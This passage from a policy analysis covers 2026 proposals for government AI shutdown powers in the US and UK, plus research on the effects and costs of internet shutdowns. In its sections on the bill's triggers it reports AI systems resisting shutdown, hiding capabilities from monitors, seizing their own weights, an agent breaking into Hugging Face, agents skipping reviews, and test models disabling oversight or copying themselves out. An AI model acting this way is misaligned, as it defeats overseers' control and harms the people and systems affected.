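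On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had excused procedural failings because a proper process wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If other courts follow that reasoning, a company denied a hearing before a shutdown may gain little by complaining about it later. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the designation still in force, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

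Neither court ruled on the June order, which came from a different department. Still, some evidence suggests that the administration singled Anthropic out. Jassy had raised concerns about every leading developer, yet the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. In September Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", which sounds more like a judgment of the company's conduct than of the two models' safety.

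Other facts make revenge a less likely motive. One of Anthropic's own investors supplied the warning, and the dispute over the South Korean firm had given officials a separate reason for distrust. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. That request was not an order and followed two weeks of criticism, but it suggests that officials were concerned about more than one company. Unequal treatment seems likely, but a retaliatory motive for the June order remains unproven.

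### Why both sides cite the episode

Anthropic objected to the order but supports a shutdown power in principle. It said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Maldonado's version would include written notice, a chance to respond, deadlines and an appeal, and would use milder remedies before a complete shutdown. On this view, officials have already shown that they will shut down a model without a dedicated law, so Congress may as well write one that restrains them.

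Representative Ted Lieu signed the House letter questioning Lutnick's authority. In his office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, he later cited the restrictions on Mythos and Fable in support of H.R. 9917, his bill for a dedicated shutdown power. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the government to have this power and also want it to explain its actions.

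The same facts give opponents of a new statute reason to distrust the officials who would use it. Lutnick applied a power meant for military intelligence users in certain countries to nearly everyone in the world, without publishing his reasons, and then used the shutdown to obtain undisclosed commitments. An official willing to read an export regulation so broadly might read a phrase like "unacceptable risk" in an AI law the same way, and courts would find it harder to set aside an order based on a dedicated statute than one based on a strained reading of the export rules.

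A new statute would also leave the export power in place unless Congress limited it. The Senate's 2010 cybersecurity bill had the same flaw, since it would have left section 706 in place. A commerce secretary who wanted to avoid a new AI law's notice and appeal rules could send another is-informed letter, so a law meant to prevent a repeat of June 2026 would have to say whether export controls still apply to the use of hosted models.

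## The AI shutdown bills of 2026 in the United States and Britain

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the US government a dedicated power to shut down frontier models but would leave in place the export powers that Lutnick used in June. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. British parliamentarians proposed a similar power that summer as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. By late November, neither legislature had adopted its proposal.

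### Who and what H.R. 9917 covers

The 13 July draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the new powers to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

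Read literally, the revenue test leaves out a model launched this year, because it earned nothing last year. Regulators would do better to add up a company's revenue from all its covered systems. Even then, a rich laboratory that had trained a very powerful model but sold little would fall outside the bill.

Officials could close such gaps, because the secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the relevance of a company's work to cyber and other weapons, and how developers release their weights, but may add any other factor. The secretary needs some power to update the definitions, because a threshold tied to computing prices goes out of date quickly. But the draft sets no minimum threshold, so a later secretary could extend the shutdown power to much smaller companies without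 Congress's approval. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also define which incidents count, but the draft doesn't give the agency that power.

### What companies would have to build

Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts, users or "use patterns", and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

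The secretary must consider requiring a graduated system, in which a company could slow a model, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving services is probably the most useful idea in the bill. If a hospital's software runs on a model, last year's version may keep it working while engineers investigate the new one. But the secretary could consider these options and still leave them out of the rule.

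A company that lacks the required capability could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the entire $500 million revenue of a company that only just met the revenue test. DHS would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either penalty.

Under the draft, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a faulty report, but the exception seems to cover the shutdown mechanism too. If the mechanism failed in an emergency, the company might owe nothing as long as it repaired the fault within 30 days.

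### Four kinds of incident

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. A covered incident is one of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
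- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind has a minimum level of harm, and the fourth could cover quite ordinary events. Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by a security specialist, describes what his company, HelmGuard, found when it monitored its own AI agents. The agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software without being asked. Miller has a commercial interest in such stories, but his examples are believable. If those agents ran on a covered model, each lapse would arguably be a loss of control, and the secretary would have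 grounds to act against the model's developer.

The triggers are therefore much more specific than "public safety" in India's law, but the loosest of them might be met in an ordinary week. The main limit is then the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would make a worldwide shutdown over a skipped code review unlawful. This requirement improves on the June order but is weaker than the 2010 Senate bill's demand for the least disruptive means feasible.

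An emergency order also requires that the incident has already happened. In the draft, credible risk matters only for the graduated system that the secretary may require companies to build. But Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, says it lets the government act when an AI system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe.

### From the order to the court

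If the secretary orders a company to stop inference, the company must preserve the weights and operating logs, tell users about the order as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection.

The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the model stays off in the meantime. If the company files at the last moment, the secretary has until noon the following Monday to reply, and a failure to reply counts as a refusal. This rule stops officials from postponing an answer indefinitely, but it also lets them refuse without giving reasons, which leaves a court with less to examine.

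The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in September. The draft doesn't require the company to wait for the secretary's reply first, and it doesn't stop the judges from suspending an order while they consider it, but it sets them no deadline. The June order lasted 18 days. A full ruling would probably take longer, so the company's best hope would be a temporary suspension, which judges may be reluctant to grant when officials are warning of a system out of control.

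Only the company that received the order can use these procedures. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need another legal basis.

### Where officials could misuse the bill

Unlike an Indian shutdown order, an order under H.R. 9917 lasts until the secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside. Nobody outside the executive branch has to approve it in advance, even when there is time to go to a judge. The secretary must report to Congress on the finding, the measures and the company involved, but a report sent a year later would satisfy the bill's wording.

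Under the draft, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, so outsiders would struggle to check the secretary's account of an incident.

The most worrying clause requires companies to be able to suspend any user whom they "or the Secretary" identify as posing a risk of a covered incident or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". The violation could be of any law, including a rule about protest permits. Companies write their own terms of service, which often forbid legal activity. The bill would give suspended users no hearing or appeal.

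Companies must have the ability the clause describes, but the secretary can order them to use it only after a covered incident. Proportionality should then rule out suspending people who had nothing to do with that incident, which would leave the reference to other violations with no purpose in an emergency. The reference could still help an official who wanted to name a troublesome user, without issuing an order, to a company that has the mechanism ready and doesn't want to annoy DHS. Congress could remove most of this risk by limiting the clause to users connected with a covered incident.

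H.R. 9917 is worse than the 2010 bill on duration but better than the procedure Lutnick used, because it has stated triggers, notice to users and a route to court.

### The two incidents behind the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to the June order and a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill as drafted probably covers neither event.

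Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face. Roll Call quotes the company as saying this happened "during an internal evaluation" that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out the problem that a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

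DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agent escaped. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. It's also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model, because it applies to companies that offer their systems to others. OpenAI would probably be covered because of its public models, but a laboratory that hadn't released anything wouldn't be covered.

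There is a good reason to exclude tests, which is that developers might run fewer of them if every result exposed them to a shutdown order. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, says that in controlled tests advanced models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Developers set up these tests to find such behaviour. The exclusion could protect testing even if it covered only behaviour that stays inside the test and ended when a system reached somebody else's computers.

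The June jailbreak doesn't fit the four triggers well either. Nobody reported deaths or large losses, and the model hadn't hidden anything or resisted being switched off. A government lawyer might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and their work may count as structured testing. A commerce secretary facing the same facts would still have a reason to use export law.

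### Support, opposition and prospects

The bill's supporters mostly point to a gap in current law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies with good controls to win customers. That is plausible for a company's own controls but less so for a government's power to override them, because Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening when a minister used such a power.

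Congressman Ted Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, the poll measured support for the capability, not for giving the homeland security secretary the authority to use it.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the debate is premature. In Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), he says AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. He has a point about hosted models, which their operators can already switch off. But the Hugging Face breach showed that agents can get into other people's computers, and a shutdown mechanism that nobody has tested may not work when it is needed. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other,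 since DHS may not learn of an incident without monitoring, or be able to do much about it without a working shutdown mechanism.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Giella, it would have required developers to install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency, and the Senate blocked it in September. The duty Giella describes is the less contentious half of H.R. 9917, so the Kennedy bill's failure is a poor sign for H.R. 9917, which also includes a government power.

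H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Lieu has said this "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. His position improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, and his party will control both chambers in January. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation, although a bill with a Republican co-sponsor might be an exception.

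Broadband Breakfast describes a competing effort, the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum, so the disagreement may be narrowing. But it has been taking up the time of the same few members who would have to push a shutdown bill through.

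### California's veto and the EU's power

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the copies they controlled. No official could have directly ordered one, though the state's attorney general could have sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The same objection applies to the cost threshold in H.R. 9917, and the annual updates only partly answer it.

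Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They concern access to the EU market, so a developer could comply by withdrawing the model there while its servers kept running for everyone else.

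### Britain's "last-resort" clause

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed Britain's first version of a shutdown power in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment would have let ministers make regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Eleven MPs from several parties had signed it by early June.

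To use the power, the secretary of state must have reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a relevant computer network is compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that it poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. Unlike H.R. 9917, the clause would let the government act before the worst harm occurs, and it covers people who use AI to attack a network as well as systems acting on their own. The catastrophic-risk requirement partly offsets that breadth.

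Despite the "last-resort" label, the clause does not require the secretary of state to try a milder measure first or decide that none would work. It also sets no expiry. A data centre would have to complete incident reporting and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it could reopen.

Parliament would get a report within seven days, followed by a debate as soon as practicable, which is much better than the American draft's open-ended duty. The role of the courts is less clear. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would get as much notice as possible and could go to the High Court. But the clause provides for notice and the right to apply to the court in cases of enforcement action, such as closing premises when an operator has broken the rules, and doesn't expressly provide for either when the original shutdown direction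 is given. An operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review of that direction.

Closing a data centre also affects everyone else who uses it. Sobel told the Commons on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), that the government believes almost all economic activity depends on data centres. An order meant to protect hospitals could cut a hospital off from its records, yet the clause doesn't require the secretary of state to consider this risk.

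The Commons evidently didn't adopt Sobel's clause, because the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed nearly the same one in the Lords, with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and adds prison terms of up to two years for failing to meet them. The extra subsection on penalties seems to have shifted the numbering, so the provision on notice and the High Court now refers to the wrong paragraphs. A court could probably correct for the error, but that provision is the clause's main safeguard against misuse.

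Clement-Jones also proposed a milder power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and suspend any that failed to meet the standards. Ministers would have to set procedures for notice, representations and appeal. This power would be slower to use in an emergency, but companies would know the standards beforehand.

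### The British government's reply

Clement-Jones said the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. In September the government rejected the call for a kill switch. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the government as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and reports its argument that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

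This is a good answer for models that run abroad, including most of those that British users rely on. It doesn't address attacks launched from British data centres or dangerous systems under development in Britain, which were the concerns raised by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's amendment. A British minister could stop those, at least until the operator moved the work to another country.

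Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a different objection from industry, that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. Four days after the June order, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, raised a similar concern, citing the loss of Fable 5 as a reason to worry that foreign decisions could derail the government's digital plans. A British shutdown power wouldn't have restored access to Fable 5.

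The government then took up a narrower measure. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment on investigating AI-related cyber incidents and preventing repeats, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports.

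Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament has little time to examine it. She fears that more regulation will delay British access to new models, and cites research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US. Miller instead considers the clause too weak. He says it lets the government gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves companies free not to report near misses. Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

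Neither critic describes a power to shut anything down. MPs debated the bill again in late November, after the Lords added the clause on AI agents.

### The shutdown channel as a target

Any mechanism that can disable an important system quickly is useful to an attacker. Past abuse of wiretapping systems is a reason to take this risk seriously. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, hackers linked to China broke into US telecoms companies and reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, a capability that US law requires those companies to maintain.

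The comparison is imperfect, because a stolen wiretap can go unnoticed for months, while customers notice a false shutdown within minutes. The operator can then restart the model from the weights it still has. But even a short outage could do damage if hospitals, banks or network defenders depended on the model, and an attacker might time it to coincide with something worse. An intruder could also quietly disable the shutdown mechanism so that it failed when the company needed it, and a capable AI system might try to do the same.

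H.R. 9917 adds less of this risk than its popular name suggests, because the company's own staff carry out the DHS secretary's order, mostly with controls that an operator of a hosted model already has. The more likely attack is a forged order. DHS used this possibility to justify keeping its wireless shutdown procedure secret, and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day has a strong incentive to obey before checking. The draft doesn't explain how a company should verify an order. A call back to a known official and a second person's approval would catch most forgeries.

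The British clause carries more risk because it would require new technical infrastructure in data centres and "secure communication channels" for the secretary of state. Anyone who broke into those systems might be able to cut off every customer in a data centre. In the same June debate, MPs warned about kill switches in equipment imported from China, and one recalled that Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of buses. The MPs were worried about a hostile government controlling the switch, and a British-built one would pose a similar danger if that government's hackers gained access to it.

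The clause does require regular emergency exercises, which should expose faults and show staff what a genuine order looks like. H.R. 9917 does not. It requires CISA to publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting systems down. That deadline falls three months after the one for the rule that would make companies build the shutdown mechanism.

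## What shutdowns achieve, what they cost, and whether cost restrains governments

A legislature that creates a shutdown power assumes that using it will prevent more harm than it causes. Researchers can partly test this assumption for internet shutdowns, because the shutdowns are visible in network data, and news reports and casualty lists record the protests and killings around them.

The main difficulty in measuring what shutdowns achieve is that governments cut service when they already expect trouble. If a district has more riots during a shutdown than its neighbours do, the riots may be the reason officials ordered it. The bias can also make shutdowns look more effective than they are. Officials who cut service at the height of a riot will often see calm return within days, and they may credit the shutdown when calm would have returned anyway.

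### Protest and violence

The best-known argument that shutdowns backfire is political scientist Navid Hassanpour's 2011 conference paper on Egypt, which argued that the shutdown of 28 January had made the uprising larger. Slee (2011), who reviewed the draft, describes its model as a network in which each person protests once enough of their neighbours do. A few people will protest regardless, and they can set off the rest.

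Hassanpour thought the blackout contributed to this process. As CBS News explains, people who had ignored the protests had to go outside to check on relatives and find out what was happening. They talked face to face, and the government could no longer spread its version of events online. Protests that had been concentrated around Tahrir Square broke out across Cairo that day, and by evening the army had replaced the overwhelmed police.

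The sequence fits his theory, but the protest on 28 January would probably have been large even with the internet on. Turnout on 25 January had far exceeded expectations and persuaded many people to join the next major protest. Gerbaudo's *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* also treats 28 January as the tipping point, but nobody can know what would have happened that day if phones had been working. Egypt is good evidence that a shutdown can fail to stop an uprising, but much weaker evidence that it can make one grow.

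In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) compared daily records of killings by Syrian government forces with nationwide internet outages. The government killed significantly more people around the outages, above all in areas where its forces were fighting armed opponents. According to the digital-rights group EFF, her data run from March 2011 to September 2013, and the killings began to rise just before the connection went down. Gohdes concludes that the blackouts were part of military operations and meant to make it harder for rebels to coordinate.

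This doesn't show that the blackouts caused the extra deaths, but her argument doesn't require that, since she thinks the army planned both together. It does require the government to have caused the blackouts. *Civil War and Contagion in Small Worlds* (Hassanpour, 2017) discusses a claim by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that American hackers caused the longest one, in 2012, by accidentally disabling a router at a Syrian provider. If Snowden is right, the army can't have planned the 2012 blackout.

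According to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, Gohdes later found that the Syrian government's violence was more targeted where it allowed more internet access and more indiscriminate where it restricted access. Internet access probably helps an army find the people it is looking for.

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that shutdowns in India were associated with much larger increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that people who lose the means to coordinate turn to violence because a riot, unlike a peaceful march, doesn't take planning. But when the state also used violence during a shutdown, peaceful protest increased.

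The explanation is plausible, but the selection problem is most serious in India. Human Rights Watch's *India* counts 127 shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir in the three years to the end of 2022. States ordered 54 of them over protests and 18 over communal violence, so in those cases officials were reacting to unrest or expecting it. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that Indian shutdowns fit a pattern of targeting political opponents. Places with a strong opposition might have had more protests even without shutdowns.

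More recent work on Myanmar avoids part of this problem. In March 2021 the junta cut mobile data everywhere at once, rather than picking the townships where it expected the most trouble. The cut still had more effect where more people had been online. In *Technology of liberation or control?*, Fertig modelled the reach of mobile signals to estimate how many people in each township had usable internet, then compared how protests changed in well-connected and poorly connected townships, a method called difference-in-differences.

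When the shutdown took effect, protests fell by about 25% nationwide, and daily Facebook posts fell by more than half. For every additional 10,000 people with internet access in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9%. Fertig found no corresponding change in armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the shutdown, because well-connected townships are presumably more urban and killings of protesters were rising sharply in the same weeks. If soldiers were more brutal in the cities, some of the drop in protests there came from fear of being shot. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that a shutdown can suppress protest. It also undermines the usual official justification, since the shutdown reduced demonstrations but left violence unchanged.

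The effect didn't last either. Later shutdowns in Myanmar still reduced Facebook use but had no significant effect on protests. Fertig thinks people had stopped discussing politics on Facebook because the junta was arresting them for it. IPA, a research organisation that supported the project, reports in its summary *Technology of Liberation or Control?* that internet access in Myanmar was associated with more political violence and more military control over the longer term.

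These findings don't rule out that shutting down the internet in one town for a few hours could stop a rumour from getting someone killed. Such a success would be very hard to detect, because no one can observe a murder that was prevented.

### Estimating the losses

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's shutdown cost $90 million over five days, or $18 million a day. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, went further and priced 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. For a national shutdown, his formula is:

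loss = annual GDP × share of the year offline × digital share of the economy + multiplier effect

The digital share is the percentage of GDP that comes from the internet, and it averaged 4.9% in developing countries. The multiplier is supposed to account for losses in businesses that depend on digital ones. West took it from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but his example of a week-long US outage works only if the total loss is about 2.54 times the direct loss.

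Suppose a government cuts the internet for five days in a country with a GDP of $100 billion, 5% of which comes from the digital economy. The digital economy produces $5 billion a year, or $13.7 million a day, so the direct loss is about $68 million. The multiplier raises the loss to $174 million.

West also multiplies by the share of the population affected if the shutdown is local, and by the number of mobile subscriptions per person if it is a mobile shutdown. If the government blocks only free apps, he replaces the digital share with 0.23% of GDP, an estimate of what such services added to the US economy. Each change to the example below starts from the $174 million case.

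| Change to the example | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| No change | $174 million |
| No multiplier | $68 million |
| Customers make up half the lost business later | $87 million |
| Mobile data only, with 80 subscriptions per 100 people | $139 million |
| One region with a tenth of the population | $17 million |
| Free apps only | $8 million |

The multiplier is the weakest part of the method. It measures how many jobs depend on the internet over the long run, but a five-day outage doesn't close a café near a software company. The formula also assumes that all digital business stops and none of it is made up later, although someone who can't order shoes on Tuesday may well order them on Sunday.

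The narrower versions also have problems. Multiplying by population assigns the same cost to a shutdown in the financial district as to one affecting the same number of farmers. In a country with 120 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, the mobile formula, taken literally, gives a higher cost for cutting mobile data than for cutting the whole internet.

West still calls his $2.4 billion estimate conservative because it leaves out lost tax revenue, lower productivity and damage to investors' confidence. These are real omissions, but a reader can't check whether they make up for the other assumptions.

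Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) gives much lower figures. Facebook commissioned it and had a clear interest in showing that blocking the internet is expensive. Deloitte estimates the daily loss per 10 million people at $23.6 million in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. In its three examples, these losses equal 1.9%, 1% and 0.4% of a day's GDP. Throttling that halves connection speeds costs about 0.15%.

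The country in the worked example produces $274 million a day. On Deloitte's percentages, five days offline would cost it between $5 million and $26 million, depending on how connected it was. West's formula gives a figure roughly 7 to 32 times as high, because West counted nearly all digital business as lost and then added the multiplier, whereas Deloitte relied on research into how internet access affects growth over longer periods. Deloitte warns that even its own figures may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns.

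Deloitte's estimate of a shutdown's cost depends heavily on how well connected the country is. For Egypt, with 80 million people, a five-day shutdown would cost about $24 million at Deloitte's rate for poorly connected countries and $264 million at its rate for moderately connected ones. The OECD's estimate of $90 million falls between the two.

Many news reports use COST, an online calculator from NetBlocks that adapts West's formula and a related one for Africa. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, object that no document explains how the calculator applies these formulas and that its data date from 2021. They also doubt that the formulas separate the cost of a shutdown from the cost of other economic troubles. This is a serious problem when a government has cut the internet because of a war.

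Tagat and colleagues, who are affiliated with the Internet Society, propose the NetLoss model instead. It uses data from 92 countries and has two stages. The simplified equations below leave out the estimated weight for each item.

chance of a shutdown = earlier shutdowns + government's technical capacity + conflict + elections + features of the country's internet

economic outcome = predicted chance of a shutdown + inflation, education and other features of the country

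Using elections and technical capacity to isolate a shutdown's economic effect works only if both affect the economy solely by making shutdowns more or less likely. That is doubtful for technical capacity, because a state that can shut down the internet nationwide often controls much of the economy too. Tagat and colleagues cite evidence that elections don't affect growth in OECD countries, but most shutdowns happen elsewhere.

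Their results are also hard to accept as written. They report that a 1% increase in the probability of a shutdown goes with a 15.6% fall in GDP per person. If 1% means one percentage point, a ten-point rise would wipe out most of an economy. The 15.6% is probably the difference between no shutdown and a certain one, which would still be a very large effect.

They also estimate that each additional day offline costs $86.58 per person. In their data, countries with shutdowns had an average GDP per person of about $7,500 a year, or $21 a day. The estimate is about four times that daily figure, so output lost on the day itself can't account for all of it. The estimate may also include lasting damage to investment, or the effects of wars and crises that accompany long shutdowns.

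Annual global estimates of the cost of shutdowns come largely from Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs. According to a campaigners' guide from Advocacy Assembly, Top10VPN estimated that shutdowns in 2023 cost $9.01 billion and affected 747 million people. The site benefits from publicity about shutdowns because people buy VPNs to get around blocks. Its figures may still be right, but this is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

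The World Bank, which has a less obvious interest in the result, estimated that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021, according to Tagat and colleagues. More than a third of the companies the Bank surveyed said limited internet access had severely constrained their business. Even here, the effects of the shutdowns are difficult to separate from those of the coup.

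### Wages, schooling, health and evidence of killings

Formulas based on GDP value a lost day by what people earn, so a shutdown in a poor district adds little to a national cost estimate, even though it can be very expensive for the people who live there. The Indian news site Article 14 reports on a labourer in Rajasthan who depends on the government's rural jobs scheme. During a shutdown she gets no work or pay, and she can't withdraw money or collect her food rations.

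The long shutdown that began in Kashmir in 2019 left 500,000 people unemployed, including textile workers and a financial consultant, according to the Internet Society's *How India's internet shutdowns are disrupting its economy*. The figure doesn't separate the effects of losing the internet from those of the curfews and other restrictions of those months.

The evidence on schooling has the same problem. Schools in Jammu and Kashmir reopened in 2022 after 32 months, and administrators told Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, that children from poorer families had suffered most because they struggled to reach online classes. The pandemic would have closed schools anyway, but the 2G limit on mobile data made online classes, the usual substitute, hard to use.

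The evidence on health care consists mostly of individual incidents. In March 2015 Pakistan switched off mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade near Islamabad, and West notes that this affected a major hospital. When an earthquake hit Jammu and Kashmir in 2019, a month after the restrictions began, residents couldn't reach basic disaster services or receive calls from relatives elsewhere, according to ICNL, a legal organisation that supports civil society. ICNL also points out that shutdowns cut off online support for victims of domestic violence, which mattered more when Covid kept people at home. These incidents show how a shutdown can endanger people, but can't be used to estimate how many people have died.

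Gohdes found no support in Syria for the claim, often made by campaigners, that governments use shutdowns to hide killings. She estimated how many deaths had gone undocumented before and during the outages. Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* adds that fighting had already increased the day before the blackouts, which would be odd if the government was trying to conceal an atrocity.

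Her result concerns whether a death eventually appears on a list, not how long that takes. Shutdowns may also delay reporting. The Manipur video took eleven weeks to become widely known, and Jayshree Bajoria of Human Rights Watch told the Daily Dot that people would probably have reported such abuses sooner with internet access. Such a delay can protect the perpetrators even if researchers later count every victim. Syria also had several groups compiling lists of the dead, so the finding may not hold where nobody is keeping count.

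### Whether cost restrains governments

Many campaigners hope that estimates of the economic cost will persuade officials where appeals to rights have failed. *The Economic Cost of Internet Shutdowns*, a post republished on the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan technology-policy network, welcomed the Brookings and Deloitte figures because governments "understand money language more than human rights".

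Cost seems to affect how governments shut down the internet, as with Iran's night-time mobile cuts in 2022. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre say that regional shutdowns last longer on average than national ones because their practical, economic and reputational effects are smaller. The data on duration don't show officials' motives, but longer regional shutdowns are what one would expect if officials cared about losses. Bihar's exemptions for banking and railways are also consistent with that concern.

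Cost may also have helped end the shutdowns in Sudan in 2021 and Iran in 2026, but both governments were under other pressures, so neither case shows that cost was decisive.

Shutdowns that governments dropped because of the expense are even harder to find, partly because nobody records the ones that a finance minister talks a president out of. Lists of shutdowns include only the cases where cost failed to deter the government, which biases the evidence against the campaigners' claim.

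Cost does not seem to be a strong restraint, because governments keep repeating shutdowns. West put India's losses in 2015–16 at $968 million, the highest of any country, and Iraq's at $209 million. Both countries have kept cutting internet access in the decade since. The Internet Freedom Foundation says that Indian state authorities still order shutdowns frequently, even though researchers and advocates have given them evidence of the social and economic harm several times. Myanmar's junta imposed dozens of shutdowns in 2025, after the World Bank had put the country's losses in the billions.

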